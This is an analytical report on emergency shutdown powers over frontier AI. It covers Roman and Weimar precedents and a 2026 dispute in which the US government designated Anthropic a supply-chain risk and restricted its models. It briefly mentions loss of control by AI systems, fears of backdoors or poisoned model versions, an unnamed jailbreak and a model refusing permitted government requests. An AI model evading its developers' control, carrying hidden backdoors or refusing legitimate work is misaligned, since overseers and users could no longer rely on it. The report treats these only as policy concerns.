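# Oversight bodies for advanced AI and the abuse of emergency powers

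## What AI oversight bodies and emergency powers are

An oversight body for advanced AI is an institution outside an AI developer's management with authority to inspect, test, restrict or penalise the developer's work. It may be a government agency or a unit inside a ministry. Under some proposals, part of the job would go to an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that checks a developer's safety measures on behalf of the public or the state. An emergency power is legal authority to act at once, postponing or skipping some ordinary procedures, because waiting is judged too dangerous. Governments are now considering laws that would combine the two and let a minister, an agency or a court issue a shutdown order, which is a binding instruction to stop running an AI system or to cut off access to it.

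The argument for such a power is that an AI system might do serious damage in hours, and a regulator who must hold hearings first would act too late. But a government could also use a shutdown order against a harmless system whose maker has annoyed it. Lawyers and political theorists have argued about similar powers since ancient Rome, and much of what they found applies to AI, but it helps to know first what a shutdown order would physically shut down.

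### What there is to stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, their cost, or their developer's revenue.

Developers train a model by running data through a very large mathematical function on thousands of specialised chips, while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the function's behaviour to improve its outputs. This can take months. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough of the right chips can run the model. Running it is called inference, in which the chips use the weights to compute an answer to a user's request. To serve a model to the public, the developer keeps copies of the weights in its own or a cloud company's data centres, and customers reach them through an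 app or a programming interface. Thousands of copies of one model may be running in several countries at once.

An official can therefore order a halt to training, inference or user access, or close a whole data centre. Halting training keeps a new model from being finished but does not affect models already in use. Few outsiders would notice, and because developers save their progress as they go, the main effects are delay and idle chips. Stopping inference makes a model unavailable to everyone, including the developer's staff, but the weights stay on disk and the developer could restart the model quickly. Cutting off user access is narrower, because the developer can keep running the model internally. It therefore may not prevent loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend, in ways they cannot readily stop, since this can happen inside the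 developer's own network. Access orders can also affect more people than intended. When the US government told the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Closing the data centre is the bluntest option, because it may also take down unrelated services, such as a hospital's records.

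None of this affects copies of the weights that the developer has published or someone has stolen. A shutdown order is most effective against a company that is easy to find and usually obeys the law, but unfortunately a government can also bully that kind of company most easily.

### Ordinary oversight and emergency power

Most of an oversight body's work is slow. It collects reports, tests models before and after release, questions staff, and fines developers who break the rules. To impose a serious measure, it normally gives notice, hears the developer's reply, publishes its reasons and faces an appeal, often before the measure takes effect. An emergency power lets it have a system shut down first and hear the arguments afterwards.

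Anyone drafting such a power has to name a holder (the person or body entitled to use it) and a trigger (the condition that must be met before they can use it). Most drafters will also want a sunset clause, which ends the power or a particular order on a set date unless someone renews it. A developer who thinks an order is unlawful can ask a court for a stay, which suspends the order while the court decides whether it is legal.

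Routine oversight and emergency powers depend on each other. Bank supervisors assign permanent teams to the largest banks partly because a bank can collapse between scheduled inspections, and a team that already knows the bank can assess a sudden warning. An official who first learns of an AI model during a crisis must rely mostly on what the developer, or the developer's rival, chooses to tell them.

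### Two errors and three kinds of abuse

The holder of an emergency power may fail to act in a real emergency, or may use the power when there is no emergency or for some other purpose. Safeguards against either error tend to make the other more likely. Requiring a second signature and a judge's approval, for example, makes it harder to order a shutdown on a pretext, but it also takes hours that a real emergency may not allow.

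Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the net harm a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm a needless shutdown would cause. An honest holder of the shutdown power who wants to minimise expected harm should act when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is fifty times *C*, the threshold is about 2 per cent. An honest holder is right to act just above that threshold, even though nearly all such shutdowns will turn out to be needless. A false alarm therefore doesn't prove bad faith, and a dishonest holder can justify a shutdown by claiming a 3 per cent risk that nobody can check. The formula helps only if someone other than the holder can examine the evidence for *p*.

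Some needless shutdowns are honest mistakes, but others are abuses of power, which take different forms and call for different defences. Retaliation is the use of a power to punish someone for criticism or refusal while citing safety or security. For example, a minister might suspend a company's model, citing unspecified risks, nine days after its chief executive testifies against the minister's surveillance bill. Mandate creep is the gradual use of a power for purposes it was not granted for, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An agency might gain the power to stop models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and six years later its staff might be using that power to remove a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. Entrenchment is the use of emergency authority to weaken rivals, courts or elections so that the holder stays in power. For example, three weeks before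 an election, a government facing defeat might shut down the AI service the opposition uses to run its campaign.

### The Roman dictatorship

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of national traditions, divides theories of how to allow emergency action while preventing abuse into two camps. Legalists want every response to a crisis to be based on law and limited by written constraints. Extralegalists hold that serious crises call for action outside the law.

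Legalists' favourite example is the Roman Republic. Two consuls shared supreme command for a year at a time, and each could veto the other, which guarded against kings but could produce deadlock. In times of great danger, a consul could appoint a dictator, whose decisions no other magistrate could veto. Because the consul had to appoint someone else, he could not make himself all-powerful by announcing a crisis. According to the textbook version, the dictator served for at most six months.

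The legal theorist Lukas van den Berge questions the six-month limit in *Roman Dictatorship*. Drawing on the historian Marc de Wilde, he argues that the ancient sources seldom mention it, and that later writers, above all the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, turned it into a strict legal rule. Of ninety-four recorded dictators, six seem to have stayed well beyond six months, and no surviving source reports a dispute about it. Seven passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, which dictators could not do under the standard account. In van den Berge's account, the stronger restraints were informal. Romans expected a dictator to leave once the job was done, and they held magistrates to *fides publica*, a legal, moral and religious duty of good faith towards the public.

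These restraints apparently held for three centuries, since van den Berge finds no reported abuse before the first century BC. This evidence calls for some caution because the main source for the early period is Livy, who wrote long after the events and wanted to give readers examples of good and bad character. What counts as abuse also depends on whom one asks. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1926) pointed out in *Dictatorship* that, in the canonical account, the office was used mainly against the plebeians, the common citizens, in domestic political struggles, although he doubted that the older stories of dictators putting down revolts were authentic.

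After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years, but emergency government continued under other names. Provincial governors had no colleague who could veto their decisions. In 133 BC the Senate began making the consuls responsible for the security of the state, which the consuls took as permission to act without legal limits against citizens labelled opponents of the existing order. In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla had himself made dictator for an indefinite period under a special law, and used the office against his personal enemies. Julius Caesar had himself appointed dictator four times and ended as dictator for life.

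By then the separation between appointing and acting was a formality, because nobody in Rome could safely refuse a man with a loyal army. The custom of leaving early lasted only as long as dictators chose to honour it. Machiavelli defended the dictatorship by arguing that ambition and armies, not the title, made Sulla and Caesar tyrants. The armies would probably have been enough, but Caesar evidently valued the title, and van den Berge reads his use of it as an attempt to legitimise tyranny. An AI statute that splits the decision between two bodies therefore protects nobody if one body can dismiss the other's head. The shared good faith that the Romans relied on is also hard to copy, because a legislature cannot enact it as it can a time limit.

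### Schmitt's two dictatorships

Schmitt thought Sulla and Caesar shared only the name with the older dictators, and his best-known distinction, between commissarial and sovereign dictators, explains why. A commissarial dictator receives exceptional powers through a constitutional appointment and essentially stays within the existing constitutional order. A sovereign dictator governs after the old order has gone, to create a new one. Schmitt's examples of sovereign dictatorship include the elected assembly that ruled Germany in 1919 until the Weimar Constitution took effect, and a revolutionary party that claims to act for the people and decides for itself when they are ready to express their will.

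A commissarial dictator is restrained because the authority comes from someone else and the task has an end. A sovereign dictator claims to speak for the people, but nobody can hold the dictator to that claim. The distinction suggests a simple test for a shutdown power: when the order lapses, are the courts, elections and competing companies where they were before it, apart from the time lost?

The line is easier to define than to maintain. Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution was commissarial in form. It let the president take the measures necessary to restore public safety and suspend seven listed basic rights, and parliament could have those measures lifted. A later statute was supposed to set the details and limits, but Schmitt noted that it did not exist as of June 1926. During a military state of emergency declared under the article in the autumn of 1923, a commander in Saxony banned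 the state parliament from meeting and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers. If removing ministers counts as restoring order, the purpose of a commissarial power does little to limit it.

Schmitt went further and denied that law could ever bind such decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* reconstructs his argument, nobody can foresee what future emergencies will look like or what means they will demand, so the law can at best settle who decides. For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever can in fact decide to suspend the law. One objection in the same entry is that many Western democracies seem to contain nobody who could successfully suspend the whole law, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no legal order. Schmitt's record is another reason for suspicion, because he sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings,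 though scholars still dispute how far the theory led him there. A narrower version of his claim still holds. No legislator can list today every way in which a future AI model might become dangerous, so any trigger for emergency powers will leave something to judgment, and it will matter a good deal who judges and who can overrule them.

### Constitutions and statutes

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) distinguishes two models of emergency powers. In the constitutional model, the constitution itself provides for emergencies and specifies who may exercise which powers, as in the Roman Republic or under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. In the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that delegates special, temporary powers to the executive. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had in recent decades mostly passed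 such statutes instead of using their constitutional emergency clauses. Proposed AI shutdown laws, including the two drafts tested later in this report, follow the legislative model.

The constitutional model relies on rules that the holder of emergency powers cannot easily rewrite. In its Roman form, it also requires that whoever declares the emergency not be the one who exercises the powers. The model fails when the constitutional text is vague or when the bodies meant to check the holder are too weak to use it. The legislative model relies on a parliament to monitor the powers it has delegated and take them back. It works poorly when the government controls the parliamentary majority or when members lose interest, as they usually do after a crisis.

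In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) explained how temporary measures turn into ordinary law. Legislators rush emergency provisions through with little debate, and these can later enter the general law with no further debate. Courts that make concessions to necessity create precedents, which other judges apply in ordinary cases. New agencies outlive the crisis that produced them, and the public gets used to the emergency measures. On this account, mandate creep is normal for an emergency statute, and Gross doubted that drafting could prevent it. He thought the clean division between normal times and emergencies, on which all these designs depend, was untenable in the long run.

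### Breaking the law in the open

Gross concluded that if emergency law contaminates ordinary law, and if governments in serious danger will do what they think necessary anyway, it may be better to write no exception into the law. In his Extra-Legal Measures model, the prohibition stays absolute. An official who believes that catastrophe leaves no alternative breaks it, says so publicly, and waits for the public to judge the act, directly or through its representatives. The public may prosecute, sue or remove the official, or it may ratify the act through an indemnity law or re-election. Even if the act is ratified, the victims may be entitled to compensation. Officials cannot know in advance whether the public will forgive them, and Gross hoped this uncertainty would prevent abuse by making them break the law only when the danger is grave.

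His best illustration is a naval case from the hostilities with France. Congress had allowed American commanders to seize ships sailing *to* French ports, but President John Adams's order also covered ships coming *from* them. Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish* on its way from Jérémie, a port in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, to the Danish island of St Thomas. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages, because a president's instructions could not legalise what Congress had not allowed. Congress reimbursed Little in 1807, so the seizure stayed illegal but Little, who had acted in good faith, did not bear the cost. After General Andrew Jackson defied a court and jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815, he paid a $1,000 fine himself, and Congress took twenty-nine years to refund it.

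Gross acknowledged that officials have seldom followed the model in full. Thomas Jefferson admitted that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution, but only in a private letter. Abraham Lincoln told Congress in 1861 that he had taken measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them, which it did. At other times he suggested that necessity had made such measures lawful, and later presidents preferred that argument. Personal liability is also less of a threat than it was, because the US government now pays the damages almost automatically when officials lose such cases. An official who expects political allies to ratify the measure and the treasury to pay the damages risks little. The people asked to forgive are also often those the measure protected, while its target may be an unpopular minority or company.

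Gross had wars, rebellions and terrorism in mind, where the state acts through its own soldiers and police. Shutting down an AI model usually requires the developer to act. A minister with no legal authority to order a shutdown can still ask for one, and a company that depends on government contracts may well agree. The company can then announce the suspension as its own decision, leaving no open breach of law for anyone to ratify or condemn.

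## How the United States used security powers against an AI company in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but it refused when officials asked it to drop its last restrictions on military use of its models. Over the next four months the US government used two security powers against the company. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work, and the Commerce Department issued the June order about foreign users. Congress had not written either power to stop AI models, so the two episodes show how much officials can do with laws written for other purposes.

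### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision. These prohibitions were purely contractual. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

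In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. Both sides also argued in public. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract, and Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

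On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. Hegseth also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Designating the company a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using, while compelling the company to supply it implies that the Pentagon needs it. The two threats therefore contradict each other as assessments of risk, though they make sense together as bargaining tactics because either would hurt the company.

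Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company and barred every firm that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off access that day.

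### One decision under two statutes

The legal paperwork came after the posts. Michael finished a four-page risk memo one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. Hegseth relied on two similar-sounding statutes whose differences mattered a good deal in court.

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried about malicious code and tampered components in military systems. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered.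 Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Its definition, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers sabotage by "any person" and ends with a broader catch-all, to "otherwise manipulate" a product. An agency head must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding, but may act first and give notice later after finding an urgent national security interest. This exception makes § 4713 a small emergency power. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review the agency head's decision.

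In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that could contain backdoors. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role in operations, and begun behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael later explained that the claim about an approval role came from a meeting at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of its two restrictions.

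Michael was an odd choice to write the assessment, because the regulations assign it to the intelligence under secretary and Michael was negotiating the contract at the time. On the morning of 4 March, after the designations had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

The label immediately hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company to express doubts, and one partner moved its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

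### Two courts, two first answers

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because § 4713 cases can go only to the D.C. Circuit and its other claims belonged in a trial court. On 26 March Judge Lin, in California, suspended both social media directives and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the § 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

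The secretary's decision was therefore partly in force. Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work, as MeriTalk explained at the time. The acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, called the April order a "resounding victory for military readiness".

The courts split the same way in their final rulings. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for its speech. The government immediately told the D.C. Circuit that this had no bearing on the other case because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the § 4713 exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote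 the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

### Why the courts disagreed

The courts differed partly because they were judging different acts. Lin reviewed the President's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors, and the § 3252 designation. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped a firm that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. American courts give the government more freedom to react to speech as a customer than as a ruler. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but held that punishing a company through its other customers was the act of a ruler. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion, which looks much more like a customer turning down a product.

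The wording of the statutes also mattered. Lin read § 3252 as directed at covert acts such as hacking, and held that a supplier doesn't become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms. Section 4713 does not contain the word "adversary". The D.C. Circuit majority did not find that Anthropic meant any harm, but held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind the statute covers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary although Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, adds that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

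Henderson's dissent depended on the same question. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, and so did not rule on the free-speech claim. Henderson's remark at the May hearing, quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), suggests a reason for that reading of the statute: "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness." Whitford (2026) reported that the judge also called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach". Most of the acts that § 4713 lists, such as sabotage, are deliberate and usually secret. If "otherwise manipulate" is read in light of those acts, it does not cover a supplier that states its restrictions in the contract, but read alone it could cover almost any built-in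 limit on a product.

#### The same incidents, read differently

Judge Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute about an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform. Lin considered what appear to be the same events and thought they showed little. Claude had refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude to a software vendor. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

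The majority's concern applies even if Anthropic is entirely honest, because a model trained to follow its maker's principles may refuse an order at a bad moment, and the buyer can't fully predict when. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the government's case that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders have to plan around. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy something else but a weaker reason to call the company a security risk. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference it could still point to was its own distrust of Anthropic.

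#### Criticism or refusal

Both courts thought that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the advocacy was the reason for the harm. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the timing of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had made a $200 million agreement with it and kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the clause, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause.

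Lin relied on the timing as well. The two restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, but nobody at the Pentagon called them a security risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. Lin also applied a test more favourable to Anthropic. Once the company showed that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties, the government had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway.

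Timing can't show whether the government penalized Anthropic for its refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Michael's memo is better evidence. It lists the company's press statements among the things that raised the risk, which is hard to explain if only the contract mattered. The breadth of the penalties is also hard to explain that way, since a ban covering agencies with no national security role does not protect any weapon system. One of Lin's arguments is less convincing. A government brief had mentioned Anthropic secretly altering a future model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that the company would have been penalized even if it had signed the clause. But Hegseth had offered on 24 February to let the company avoid the penalties by signing, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March.

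#### Whether there was time to ask

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the claim that Anthropic had been denied a fair procedure, because the Pentagon notified it promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. Lin found no urgency that could justify acting under § 3252 before Anthropic could respond. A model already installed on Pentagon systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. The Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it. It had also asked Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That request is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent to allow a week for a reply, although a gradual withdrawal may well be the safest way to stop using a product one distrusts.

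A reply would have been useful, because the government dropped the central factual claim behind its national security decision about three weeks after an outsider could question it. The memo's main warning was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael repeated it in a sworn declaration on 17 March, after the company had sued, but left it out of the next declaration, on 24 March. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its true concern. Its case now rested on the possibility that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude.

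### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over all contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and some Catholic theologians supported the request. Earlier in the case, employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting the company, as had the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

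The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the panel's ruling stands. Hegseth lost under one statute but kept the exclusion under the other. This shows a risk for anyone drafting a new power with careful limits, because an official who cannot meet those limits may find an older law without them.

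### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, while both lawsuits were pending, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic and barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export-control law, even though nothing had obviously left the country.

Under US export controls, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, other than a permanent resident, counts as exporting it to that person's country. A chip designer in Texas may therefore need a licence before showing certain blueprints to a visiting foreign engineer.

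Lists of controlled items go out of date, so the regulations also let officials notify a single company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. Commerce used them in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales of advanced AI chips to China, several weeks before it issued general rules. Officials can act quickly this way because they do not have to publish a letter or hear the company before it takes effect. They can also restrict one firm without restricting its competitors.

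#### Why everyone lost access

An AI company seldom knows its users' citizenship. A typical account shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, and location is a poor guide to citizenship, since a Canadian may live in Chicago and an American in Lyon. A business may give thousands of employees access through one account. Other firms build models like Claude into their own products, whose users the developer does not know. Export penalties are heavy, and Commerce can impose civil fines without proving that a violation was intentional. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, although the order was about foreigners and the law behind it does not mention shutdowns.

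#### The two accounts

The government said it acted because of a serious jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards, and because Anthropic would not fix it. If that is right, there was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April as a tool for defensive cybersecurity work, and a model good at finding software flaws for defenders could also find them for attackers.

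Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and that rivals' models had it too. If that is right, closing two models did little for safety, because an attacker could use a competitor's model instead. The accounts are partly compatible, since a flaw that few requests trigger can still be serious because of what the model then reveals. If competitors had the same flaw, Commerce had a reason to write to them as well, but this does not show that it was wrong to write to Anthropic.

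The remedy fits the stated danger badly on either account. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, so a rule based on nationality would have left part of the danger in place. Officials who wanted the models offline while Anthropic repaired them had no statute authorizing them to order that, but they already had export controls.

Commerce later withdrew the letter. The withdrawal alone supports neither side, because a department would withdraw an order if it realised that the flaw did not justify it, or if the company had fixed a dangerous flaw. Better evidence would be whether the jailbreak still worked on the day of the withdrawal and whether Commerce had asked any competitor to fix the same flaw.

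#### Doubts about the legal basis

It is unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Someone who uses a model through an app sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay in the data centre. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, and most users see neither. Since 2009, Commerce's guidance has generally treated access to cloud computing as a service, not as an export of the underlying software. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Commerce did issue a rule in January 2025 controlling the weights of some advanced models, but that rule concerned copies of the weights, and Commerce announced in May that it would rescind it.

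The government's best reply is that an answer can contain controlled technology. If a jailbroken model explains to a foreign user how to build something on the control list, the developer has arguably released that information. But this would justify controls on certain answers more easily than a ban on all use, which would also stop a Danish teacher from getting help with a lesson plan. The provisions for "is informed" letters are also mostly tied to particular dangers, such as weapons programmes or military users in named countries, so a ban on every foreign national is hard to fit within them.

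Even a strong legal objection would have been slow to help. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal agencies and which Lin used to set aside the § 3252 designation. Companies are left mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that officials plainly exceeded their powers, which courts seldom accept.

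### What is established about motive

Some facts about the Pentagon's conduct are not in dispute. Hegseth announced the designation before Michael had written the assessment meant to justify it, and the assessment treated public criticism as part of the risk. Lin also found no evidence in the record that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure, although § 3252 requires this and Hegseth signed a statement that none was available.

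It is less certain whether officials would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin found that the government had not shown they would, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the refusal fully explained their actions. Both were deciding a question about speech, because the First Amendment protects criticism but doesn't give anyone a right to a contract. Retaliation, as this report uses the term, also includes punishing a refusal, so the majority's explanation doesn't clear the Pentagon. It then matters whether the designation protected anything that ending the contract would have left exposed. The government argued that subcontractors might build Claude into military systems without the Pentagon choosing it. That is a real gap, but Michael never mentioned it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover it.

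The evidence about the June letter is much thinner, and it proves neither a genuine emergency nor a grudge. The letter came three months after the designations, while the company was suing the government, so suspicion is reasonable. But senior White House officials had held friendly talks with Amodei about Mythos in April, and the press reported that month that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. This looks more like a government that took the model's abilities seriously than one determined to ruin its maker.

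**The Pentagon designations**

| | Social media directives and § 3252 designation | § 4713 exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | An ultimatum on 24 February, but no chance to answer the risk findings; letter received 4 March | None before the decision; notice received 4 March, full determination 19 March |
| Reasons published | Posts on 27 February; the risk memo emerged only in the lawsuit | The same memo, also after the decision |
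| Evidence tested | Yes, by a trial court; the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with installed models | Yes, by an appeals court, which found "ample support" |
| Time to first review | 27 days from the posts to the injunction | 35 days from notice to the refusal of a stay |
| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September; rehearing request pending in late November |

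**The Commerce Department letter**

| | Export-control letter of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Notice given | The regulations require none before a letter takes effect |
| Reasons published | No duty to publish; the government cited a serious jailbreak that Anthropic would not fix, and Anthropic called the flaw narrow and common to rival models |
| Evidence tested | The procedure includes no independent test |
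| Time to first review | No deadline for any review, and no ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act |
| Outcome | Anthropic disabled both models for all customers; Commerce later withdrew the letter |

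## How often emergency powers have been abused

The US government has taken too few actions against Anthropic to calculate a rate of abuse. National states of emergency, in which a government takes on extra powers at the expense of parliament, the courts and some civil rights, provide a much larger sample. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about nine in ten modern constitutions provide for them and that at least 137 countries had one between 1985 and 2014. An AI shutdown power would be far narrower, so a legislator can start from these figures but has to adjust them.

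### A starting estimate

If a holder uses a power *n* times, and each use has a probability *q* of being abusive, the chance of at least one abuse is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Few researchers have tried to measure anything like *q*. The closest attempt, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022), collected 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 of them, or 13.5 per cent, as unlawful. At that rate, there would be a 52 per cent chance that at least one of five declarations was unlawful.

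The formula wrongly treats each use of a power as independent of the others. An honest minister may use a power five times without abusing it, and a dishonest one may abuse it every time, so abuses cluster. The chance of seeing no abuse is therefore higher than the formula implies, but once there has been one, more are likely.

Circumstances also change *q*. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones, and Bjørnskov and colleagues found that unlawful emergencies followed political turmoil more often than natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely during recessions and where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds. A drafter can limit the number of grounds.

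Emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This appears to weigh against requiring a second signature on a shutdown order, but it may only mean that an extra requirement gives governments another rule to break. Declaring an emergency without the second chamber's approval is unlawful only where that approval is required.

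The whole count has the same problem, because unlawful emergencies are not always abusive and abusive ones are not always unlawful. A government can miss a procedural step and harm nobody, or jail its critics under a constitution that allows it. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that the usual pattern reversed during the pandemic, with unlawful emergencies substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was better. Yet the review *COVID-19 and democracy* cites work by Lewkowicz and colleagues in which a stronger rule of law was associated with a lower risk of democratic backsliding. These findings can both be true if law-abiding countries have stricter rules, break some of them in a hurry, and then recover. The 13.5 per cent figure is best treated as a rate of rule-breaking, and the damage needs to be measured separately.

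### Emergencies and democratic decline

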